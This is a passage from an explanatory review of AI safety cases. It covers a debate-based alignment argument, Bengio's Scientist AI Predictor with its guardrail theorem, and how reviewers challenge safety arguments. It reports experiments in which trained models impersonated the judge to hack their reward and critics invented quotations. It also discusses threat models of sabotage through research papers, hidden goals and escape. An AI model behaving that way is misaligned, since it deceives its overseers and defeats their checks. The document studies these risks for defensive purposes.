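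P(the answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

With ε at 1%, *d* = 3 and ρ = 4, more than 95% of answers are correct. But each assumption can fail on at most 1 question in 25,600, and the debaters must be within about 0.00004 of equilibrium, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. That is a very demanding version of claim 1. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the mistake.

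No theorem covers the second part. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work, may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and no judge would see both. The argument also assumes that neither the judges nor the AI model the sketch uses to imitate them has systematic biases. Trial debates on questions with known answers could test the judges, but good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can check. The institute expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

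A commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* worried that debaters might lead judges to kinds of questions that people have never considered and would answer badly. The reply was that a protocol could report uncertainty when questions stray too far from those people usually get right. The developer would then have to accept that the system can't answer some questions.

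### Why an unstable argument costs usefulness

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose a debater argues that most studies support a drug, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. So if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related, which is what ρ = 4 means.

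If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one bad study overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. We could then be certain that the conclusion is wrong while giving each supporting study only a 2% chance of being flawed, because we might know that exactly one of the 50 is flawed but not which one.

Suppose all 50 studies are sound. The estimator can still give each a 98% probability of being sound and the conclusion a probability near zero. The prover can gain only two percentage points on any one study, so it can lose with a true argument. The protocol has to allow this because it has no way to distinguish that argument from one with a single hidden flaw. The company loses a correct answer, but this doesn't let false answers through, because the proof that an estimator can beat a dishonest prover doesn't rely on stability. If this happens on a large share of the questions, the protocol is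 safe but not very useful, and a company under pressure might well go back to a weaker check.

### Claim 3: online training and total errors

After release, the agent will face new kinds of questions, and it may have behaved better in training than it does in use. The developer therefore has debaters argue over every answer and action, and retrains the agent after every *k* decisions. The finished research paper gets a stricter check. A specially trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

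The reasoning comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining adapts it, and the total cost stays small if no single decision can cost much. In the sketch's version, the total harm compared with an honest system is at most a constant times

*mk*√*T* + *m*ε′*T*.

*m* is the most harm one decision can do, *T* is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The first term is the harm that occurs during adaptation, which only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples. The second term is the harm from the remaining errors, which accumulates at a steady rate.

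As an invented example, suppose a bad decision wastes at most one hour of research, the developer retrains after every 10 decisions, ε′ is 1%, and the constant is 1.

| Decisions | Adapting (hours) | Remaining errors (hours) | Total (hours) | Hours per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 0.011 |

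The average limit falls towards 0.01 hours per decision but never below it, so online training can't remove the errors that debate training missed. Retraining after every decision would cut the first total from 1,100 hours to 200. The developer still has to show that its own retraining performs this well, that updates reach every copy of the agent, and that the agent can't switch the retraining off.

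### Claim 4: how many errors the setting can take

The institute can't predict which errors will remain, so it assumes each one does as much harm as a skilled saboteur could. It then argues that ruining a research project takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent won't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 500 actions and the error rate is at its limit of 1%, so we expect about 5 errors. If sabotage takes 20 errors and errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 3 in 10 million. But a saboteur's errors wouldn't be independent. An agent that makes 20 errors in one run and none in the next four has an average error rate of 0.8%, which is within the limit. So the limit has to hold within every run, not just on average across runs.

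The sketch lists other ways this claim could fail. Online training may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions. Separate runs may coordinate despite the resets, because they come from the same model. The agent could also mislead readers without stating anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict still leaves a debater free to choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. The institute works through only one danger, sabotage through research papers, and leaves out malicious code and escape from the data centre. The sketch's first author, posting as Marie_DB, agreed in a forum comment that claim 4 is the weakest part.

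In a high-stakes setting, where a single error can be catastrophic, claim 4 is false by definition. Claim 3 also fails, because retraining comes after the harm. Two possible remedies are to debate candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, and to search for situations in which the agent would behave badly and include them in training. The institute is "far from confident" in these techniques. It doesn't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques, and in the forum version it adds that it isn't confident the gaps can be fixed. It still sees a use for the sketch, because some important work might be low-stakes, such as early alignment research done by AI systems under careful supervision.

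### Newer theory on the first two claims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor protocol that gives both claims a better foundation. If the critic shows that an argument is too fragile, the other debater loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with calculated odds. If a debater falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of the 66 don't, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. In a debate three levels deep, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4³) of catching a lie, and 300 repetitions raise this to about 99%. Checking every branch would take 99³ judgements, nearly a million.

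Under these rules, honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, which would help with claim 1. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows errors to concentrate on a small share of questions. This difference matters for claim 2 if an agent can choose when to lie. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can work with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* judgements, so better rules of this kind can't remove the need for stability.

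An equilibrium is also no use if the debaters can't learn to reach it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small game in which every strategy is equally good for the critic by the usual worst-case standard. If the critic gives weak replies, the other debater has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and never changing it. Scoring the critic only against what it could have achieved fixes the problem in this game. In another game, debaters trained with this scoring can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake.

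Lechner and colleagues also undermine the sketch's premise that random judging errors should average out during training, leaving only systematic ones to worry about. In one of their examples, *k* random wrong verdicts cause at least 1.5*k* wrong answers on average, whatever the debaters do. In others, the worst-case multiple can be arbitrarily large. These examples are artificial games, so they don't show that real debates behave this way. But a developer now needs evidence that random judging errors average out in its own training.

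### Experiments with trained debaters and weaker judges

When the institute wrote its sketch, most of the favourable experiments used judges who couldn't see information the debaters had. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes one of these, in which training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points.

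Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired five stronger models with weaker judges that could see everything. They measured how well each judge could tell right answers from wrong ones on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic, instead of having the judge hear only the model that gave the answer, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. A developer can test for both problems before training starts.

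The largest test of debate training itself comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the debate training.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
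| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak when the model trained with a critic, and the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

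To check whether training had converged, Kenton and colleagues matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both debaters improved at first, but the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the other debater at about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling. Claim 1 needs this sort of evidence for convergence, but such evidence can't rule out exploration hacking. Models that the researchers had prompted to give wrong answers also ended up about as accurate as the others. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

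The results for claim 2 are less encouraging. A quarter of the answers were still wrong, although much of that is probably because the problems were hard, since even training on the correct answers left 23% wrong. The critic's behaviour is a bigger concern. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to tricks like this by default. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. Good play therefore didn't make the critic honest, even in runs where it made the solutions more accurate.

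Kenton and colleagues used a single critique in their main experiment, so they didn't test the recursive protocol in the theorem. In a separate study, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many speeches and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic hardly improved it further.

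The judge in these training runs was an AI model, and people may respond to debates differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The people corrected their judgements through debate, but the weaker models didn't. The sketch needs a model that reproduces human verdicts throughout training, so a developer would have to compare the model's verdicts with people's on the same debates, including debates in which people changed their minds.

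## What does an argument that ends in a proved bound look like?

Unlike the debate sketch, which needs further steps after its theorem, the argument by Bengio and colleagues ends with a theorem that puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model. The bound is the product of two numbers, and most of the argument consists of reasons to think that this product is small.

The model is the Scientist AI Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. They worry that models pick up goals nobody chose, either by imitating people or by earning rewards for pleasing them. In an interview with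 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will react to it foolishly.

The 2026 paper gives one argument that the Predictor will be accurate and another that training is unlikely to make it dangerous.

### "Someone claimed x" and "x"

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns an estimate *Q*(*y* | *x*) of the probability that *y* is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior:

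P_n(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D_n).

P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities for causal models of the world, with more weight on models with short descriptions. D_n is a fixed dataset of *n* records. The posterior is the prior updated on these records.

Most of the available records are things people wrote, and many of those are false, so the developers sort the records before training. They enter measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts. They enter everything else as a record that a certain source made a certain claim, with the date and place. For example, the record "The leaflet contains the claim that these two drugs are safe together" is true even if the drugs aren't safe together.

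Suppose the prior probability that the two drugs are safe together is 90%. A leaflet of this kind would call them safe 95% of the time if they are, and 50% of the time if they aren't, since the manufacturer wants to sell them. After reading the leaflet, the posterior is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 94%.

A model that treated the leaflet's text as fact would go to 100%, while an ordinary language model would learn to write like the leaflet.

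Whenever a record reports a claim, the training procedure must also include the claim's truth as a possible explanation for the record and assign it a probability. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in subjects like history, where it mostly sees claims. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with texts saying that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn more about the people who write such texts, but would not necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

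### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it comes close to the posterior, interprets words in their intended meaning, and is rarely confident when the posterior isn't. They prove the last property, but the proof starts from a strong assumption.

An answer counts as overconfident if the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Every such answer is off by more than five percentage points, so if errors of that size become rare as training continues, overconfident answers must become rare too. But this assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, which is most of what a skeptic would want proved. The result is also asymptotic, so a developer can't use it to work out how much training is enough. And it covers only how often overconfident answers occur on ordinary questions, so an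 attacker could still look for the exceptions.

The accuracy argument has two other important premises with only informal support. The first is that facts usually explain the records better than claims alone do. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having some property, can account for thousands of papers, while a model without the fact has to explain each paper separately. The second is that words keep their meaning when the Predictor uses them in factual statements. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings drift. If "harmful" came to mean "what most people would call harmful", the Predictor would honestly report what most people would call harmful rather than what is harmful. Developers could test for this drift with paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements.

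If the accuracy argument works, it supports a simple safety argument. With enough training, the Predictor behaves almost like the posterior, so it is safe if a system that used the posterior would be safe. But this argument covers only the end of training, and earlier steps might produce dangerous Predictors. The second argument is meant to cover every step.

### Keeping consequences out of training

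A footballer who wants to predict a match correctly can predict that his team will lose and then play badly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses this example to show how a reward for correct predictions can become a reward for steering events. A powerful AI system with such a reward might try to make the world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The training signal can depend on how well the Predictor fits the fixed dataset, but never on what happens after somebody uses its answers. Developers can't choose between two saved versions based on which one's forecasts came true after release, though they may add those outcomes to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. A company that replaced a Predictor because customers disliked its effects would also seem to break this rule, because it would be selecting for consequences.

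The Predictor still learns to forecast what its own answers would cause. Developers ask it questions such as "If you gave the answer 70%, how likely would the event be?", and no signal from the outcome flows back into the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each second, and the Predictor publishes a forecast of each step, which makes that step more likely. A Predictor that secretly aimed to bring the marker to +5 would forecast "right" whenever the marker was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. But the prior gives any future the same probability as its mirror image, in which left and right are swapped. A Predictor that treats mirror images alike must pull towards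 −5 as strongly as towards +5, so it can't follow this plan. It could still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this kind of symmetry. They require it of the training process but don't expect it of every Predictor produced during training, since ordinary errors are often lopsided. They concede that this requirement is hard to check from the outside.

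### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate the chance of a harmful event *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

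The comparison uses log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a threshold α. A separate threshold, A_safe, applies to the whole period of use. A Predictor is dangerous if

logit P_n(*H* | guarded Predictor in use) − logit P_n(*H* | every answer withheld) > A_safe.

In an invented example, A_safe is 0.69, which allows the odds of harm to double. If the chance of harm without the system is one in a million, the system may raise it to two in a million. If it is 10%, the system may raise it to about 18%. The same threshold can permit very different amounts of harm, so the designers have to choose it with a particular *H* in mind.

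Small increases can also add up. If α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds by just under 0.01, the total increase is just under 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that a system using the exact posterior would stay within A_safe throughout deployment. If this is false, even perfect training probably leads to a dangerous Predictor.

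### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. In his talk, Bengio explained the idea with the board game Go. Suppose only 1 move in 100 is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes about 100 moves. Random play then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The paper applies this to a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. *H* is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first, and harming each user takes 100 messages that the Predictor should have blocked. *H* therefore requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

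Rarity among random networks isn't enough, because training can find rare networks. Networks that play Go well are also extremely rare, and training finds them because winning earns a reward. Training a Predictor reduces its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the posterior. So Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors by loss into narrow bands and argue that dangerous ones are rare in every band. Two Predictors in the same band score equally well on this measure, even if only one has the errors that lead to harm.

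Training could still favour the dangerous Predictor for some other reason, for example because gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches it more easily. Consequence-invariance removes any direct reward for danger, so any such bias would have to be accidental. Researchers could look for it by checking whether anything that affects training, such as gradient size, predicts which Predictors in a band have a harmful pattern of errors.

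### Theorem 5.26

For a given harm *H*, threshold A_safe and width of the loss bands, the theorem is

> ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- ν_t is the probability distribution over Predictors after *t* steps of training, which varies because of random starting values and the random order of the data. The left side is the chance that the Predictor is dangerous at that step.
- R_shell describes the networks before training. Each loss band *B* contains some fraction of dangerous Predictors, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
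- C_bad limits how much training can increase that fraction. In every band and at every step, the fraction is at most C_bad times what it was before training.

The proof adds up the risk over all bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | *B*) ν_t(*B*) ≤ Σ C_bad R_shell ν_t(*B*) = C_bad R_shell.

The last step works because the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. The theorem also assumes that training can't reach Predictors that had no chance of occurring at the start.

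Here are some invented numbers:

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction before training | Increase through training | Chance that training is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | none | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in a billion | 10 times | 9% |
| Low | 1 in a trillion | 1,000 times | 90% |

R_shell is one in a million, from the high band, and C_bad is 1,000, from the low band, so the theorem gives a limit of 1 in 1,000. Calculating each band separately and adding the results gives about 1.2 in 100 million. The theorem's limit is higher because it combines the worst fraction from one band with the worst increase from another. An appendix to the paper gives a more precise version that keeps the bands separate.

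If C_bad were a million instead, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would be true but useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called a bad outcome "astronomically unlikely". That confidence comes from the argument about rarity, because the theorem would also hold if the limit were one half.

| Step | Status |
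|---|---|
| The posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved, given the prior |
| The Predictor comes close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved from the previous assumption |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or checked for each use |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued for |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Argued for |
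| The risk is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |

### How well does the rarity premise hold up?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ depends on the 10,000 errors being independent. Bengio and colleagues offer it only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure makes the premise look far safer than it is, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, and one gap in what it has learned can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one in a million Predictors in some band hasn't learned that constant flattery can make a vulnerable person dependent on a chatbot. Those Predictors may well approve all 10,000 messages because of that gap, which would make the dangerous fraction about one in a million, however many messages the harm takes.

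The guardrail makes this more likely because it compares two estimates. A Predictor that knows a lot of chemistry but nothing about what people do with its answers would estimate the same chance of harm with and without each answer. The difference would be zero, so the guardrail would release everything. This failure requires no coordination. Bengio and colleagues point out that a network that starts near 50% on every question is biased away from missing a harm, since it would have to give a low probability to miss one. That bias would help a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm, but it doesn't help this one, because two estimates of 50% also differ by zero.

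Training does penalise such ignorance, because the design requires it to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight. But the penalty for a narrower gap can be tiny. Suppose questions about harm get 1% of the weight, spread evenly over a billion questions. Ten thousand wrong answers then affect one ten-millionth of the total. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety because the training objective penalises the errors that serious harm requires. With these numbers, though, a Predictor could be extremely accurate on average and still make all 10,000 errors.

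The paper's appendix includes a proof of rarity for an idealised case, in which a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Let *d* be the number of directions, *m* the number of harmful ones, and *v* the share of the total squared error that must lie in the harmful directions before the Predictor is dangerous. If *v* is greater than *m*/*d*, the dangerous fraction is at most

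exp( −(*d*/2) × [ *v* ln(*v* / (*m*/*d*)) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*) / (1 − *m*/*d*)) ] ).

With 10,000 directions, 10 of them harmful, and a *v* of 1%, this is about 3 × 10⁻³¹. With 50 harmful directions, it is about 6 in 100,000. With 100, *v* no longer exceeds *m*/*d*, and the formula gives no limit. The result is therefore very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. If a Predictor's errors are large overall, a small share of them might also be enough to make it harmful, so an argument that harmful Predictors are rare in low-loss bands doesn't necessarily apply to high-loss ones.

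Real networks differ from this case because some kinds of error are much easier to make than others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they are among the easy ones. The chemistry example suggests that they might be, since every network starts without knowledge.

Experiments are more likely to refute the premise than to confirm it. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is too large, but a search that found none might have missed them. Researchers can't draw a random sample either, because an untrained network practically never has a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are, but say that certifying that the premise holds would still require a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling.

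A skeptical reviewer could reasonably accept that a harmful plan requiring thousands of unrelated errors will almost never arise by chance, but has less reason to accept that real dangers require many unrelated errors. For the chatbot, the developer would need evidence about how errors on different messages are correlated. One way to get it would be to train many small Predictors and check whether those that miss one harmful message tend to miss the rest.

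### What the bound leaves out

The theorem concerns dangers that arise in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover someone deliberately using an honest Predictor to cause harm, or removing the guardrail. The paper also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Such mistakes can matter a great deal, because in LawZero's toxin question a single wrongly released answer might be enough to cause harm.

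The theorem defines danger by the posterior, so its guarantee is relative to a model of the world and may not cover hazards that don't show up in the data. For example, if no record suggests that a new drug is harmful in combination with an old one, the posterior may give that harm a low probability. A Predictor that agrees with the posterior then counts as safe, even if the combination harms patients. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior.

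Agents built on the Predictor need their own safety argument, as do several Predictors that interact. An ordinary program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry out that action, which would make the whole system an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is extending the mathematics to agents by training the part that chooses actions so that it doesn't exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

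He also said that the guarantee requires training from scratch, which is expensive. Fine-tuning an existing language model would not provide it. The existing model has already learned to imitate people, so it is not a random starting point, and the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start doesn't apply. LawZero still plans to try fine-tuning, to see whether it makes models more honest.

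### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a network might become an inner optimiser, meaning that it develops a goal of its own during training even though nothing rewards that goal. They reply that a hidden goal can cause harm only through wrong answers to the guardrail's questions. A Predictor that gives enough wrong answers is dangerous by definition, so the theorem already covers it, whatever the cause of its errors. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define or detect a goal. But the case against inner optimisers still rests on the same two premises about rarity and training. An inner optimiser is also a single cause that could produce many coordinated errors.

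A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what a person would say. The Predictor's design helps because developers can ask whether *x* is true separately from whether someone would claim it. For harder questions, an Explainer component proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor gives each a probability. If a plausible explanation doesn't support the final answer, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues say this solves the problem only partly, because a network may have learned things that it can't put into words. In his talk, Bengio said that with enough data and computing power, a confident answer can be trusted, but an answer of "unknown" might conceal something the model has learned.

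Forecasts that affect their own outcome cause a different problem. If people vote for whichever candidate the Predictor predicts will win, a forecast that either candidate will win could be correct, and the Predictor has no neutral way to choose between them. The design leaves this choice to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less risk of harm. This prevents a hidden preference inside the Predictor from deciding the election, but the program's rule would still decide it.

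### Criticism from outside

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, examines an earlier result by Bengio and others on whether a Bayesian system can act as a guardrail that prevents an agent from causing harm. The guardrail considers several theories of the world that fit the data and uses the most cautious one. With high probability, the true risk is no greater than this theory's estimate. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a nonzero prior probability. The post objects that nobody can check this condition for an open-ended system without already knowing that its model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

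The objection doesn't refute Theorem 5.26, whose proof doesn't rely on a true theory. It does apply to the 2026 accuracy argument, which requires the prior to cover at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by allowing models of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should include every known scientific theory. If they are wrong, the theorem still limits the chance of a Predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior, but the posterior's estimates of danger might be inaccurate.

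The post's other objection concerns the 2025 proposal, which acknowledges that people can easily give a predictor goals by building a program around it. Whether the system stays free of goals therefore depends on what its operators do. The 2026 paper accepts this limit by confining its guarantee to the Predictor and requiring every choice outside the Predictor to follow audited rules, which someone still has to enforce.

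*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues that a system can't learn cause and effect from observation alone. Reinforcement learning, which the design rules out, lets a system act and see what happens. If this is right, it damages the accuracy argument, because the guardrail depends on causal forecasts. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes precede effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The post's author thought this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. Bengio gives a stronger answer in the 80,000 Hours interview, which is that the Predictor can learn from records of what happened when other people or AI systems acted. A clinical trial report describes an intervention even though the Predictor didn't carry it out. The Predictor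 will have more trouble with questions that nobody has tested yet.

The same post warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so such a plan would have to come from the user or another part of the system. The guardrail would then have to detect the danger, and the theorem would be relevant only if a failure to detect it required the kind of coordinated error that the rarity argument covers.

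*AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the Predictor as one part of a safer system, where it would anticipate risks and be surrounded by independent verification and operational controls. This arrangement would help with misuse and with agents, which the theorem doesn't cover. Critics also doubt that LawZero can finish in time, according to interview host Wiblin's summary. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when he recorded the interview in April 2026, and a full-scale Predictor would cost billions. Bengio plans to train small models first and persuade companies or governments to pay for the large one.

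## How does a skeptical reviewer test the argument?

Critics of Bengio's Predictor objected both to a premise and to harm that the mathematics permits. Reviews are easier to judge if both sides know in advance which objections count and what would answer them.

### Attacks and replies

The author first hands over the safety property, the assumptions and the causal links in writing. The reviewer then tries to reject the conclusion by one of these attacks:

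| Attack | What the reviewer has to produce |
|---|---|
| Reject a premise | A specific reason to think that it is false or that its support is weak |
| Break a step | A possible case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false |
| Find a permitted harm | A possible case in which every premise is true, the safety property holds, and somebody still gets hurt |

To reject a premise or break a step, a reviewer uses a defeater, which is a specific doubt attached to part of a safety case. Objecting that the safety property permits a harm is different, because the argument may contain no mistake. Every box in the diagram can be true even though the author has argued for the wrong property, so a reviewer who checks only the boxes will miss the problem.

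If the safety property is a limit on the probability of harm, the reviewer has to describe a case in which the premises hold and the probability is above that limit. A single bad outcome isn't enough to refute the argument.

The author can reply by adding support, weakening the conclusion or changing the system. New evidence takes time to collect, and the reviewer may challenge it too. A weaker conclusion may be true but too weak to justify the decision it was meant to support. Adding an assumption also weakens the conclusion, even if the wording of the safety property stays the same, because the guarantee then applies in fewer situations. If the author changes the system, the reviewer may question again any claim that depends on the changed part.

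*Computer-assisted safety argument review* sets out formal rules for such an exchange and describes software that enforces them. Only the author can change the argument. The reviewer can challenge a statement ("Why P?"), argue for its opposite, ask for information, or demand that the author resolve a conflict between two statements. The author must respond to every criticism before the reviewer's next turn, and may withdraw a statement instead of defending it. No move is designed for raising a permitted harm, so a reviewer would probably have to do so in a general comment. Two safety engineers each tried a late version of the software for about an hour and liked it. This suggests that the rules are usable, but it isn't evidence that reviewers find more flaws in an argument by using them.

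### The burden of proof and the end of the exchange

As in any safety case, the author bears the burden of proof, so the hospital doesn't switch the assistant on if a serious attack is still unanswered when time runs out. The reviewer's smaller burden is to be specific, because "I'm not convinced" gives the author nothing to fix. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt. The reviewer writes down what the problem is, which parts of the argument it affects, and where the doubt came from, such as an expert's review or a database of incidents. Recording the source helps separate doubts backed by evidence from hypothetical ones. Tracing a doubt through the argument can also reveal unnoticed dependencies.

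*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) allows acceptance only if people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if people have examined them and decided to accept them. The reviewer rejects the argument if the author can answer an attack only by weakening the conclusion until it no longer supports the decision. The author can also withdraw the argument. Acceptance is provisional, and Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval if it doesn't.

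A finding that "no credible doubt remains" could also mean that nobody looked very hard. Barrett and colleagues compare a good review to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel. They suggest that a developer appoint challengers from its own staff who didn't work on the safety case, and then bring in outsiders. The biases may not fully cancel, though, because developers usually know far more about the system than the reviewers do and decide which records to hand over.

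Another safeguard is to have someone argue the opposite. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. One strong doubt is enough for that team to succeed, so the author has to answer every doubt it raises. But a team that works entirely alone may raise objections irrelevant to the argument under review.

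### What makes a premise reasonable

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the premises of an informal argument should be "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement, which the following conditions can reduce.

If a reasonable premise is false, somebody could find out. According to Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, a security proof is interesting if it bases a security claim that is hard to refute on an assumption that is easy to refute. If a spy is reading encrypted messages, people may never notice. But if the encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, anyone can test that assumption by publishing a large number and offering a prize for its factors. The hospital's premise that "the table lists no dangerous pair as safe" is also easy to refute, because a single wrong line would do it.

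The premise also needs support that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complain that some newer assumptions are hard to separate from the schemes that use them, and in the worst case amount to little more than the claim that the scheme is secure. They want cryptographers to rely on assumptions independent of any particular scheme. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar mistake in AI safety cases. A developer cites a test as evidence that a model lacks some ability, but the test's designer had assumed that AI systems lack it.

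An author should claim no more than the argument needs. "Nurses never confirm a wrong drug name" is almost certainly false, and the argument for the redesigned hospital assistant needed only the premise that nurses miss at most 1 in 20 wrong names. A premise can also be too weak. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case that relies on the statement that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't matter. The author needs the stronger statement that the system passed N tests in a row with no other failures.

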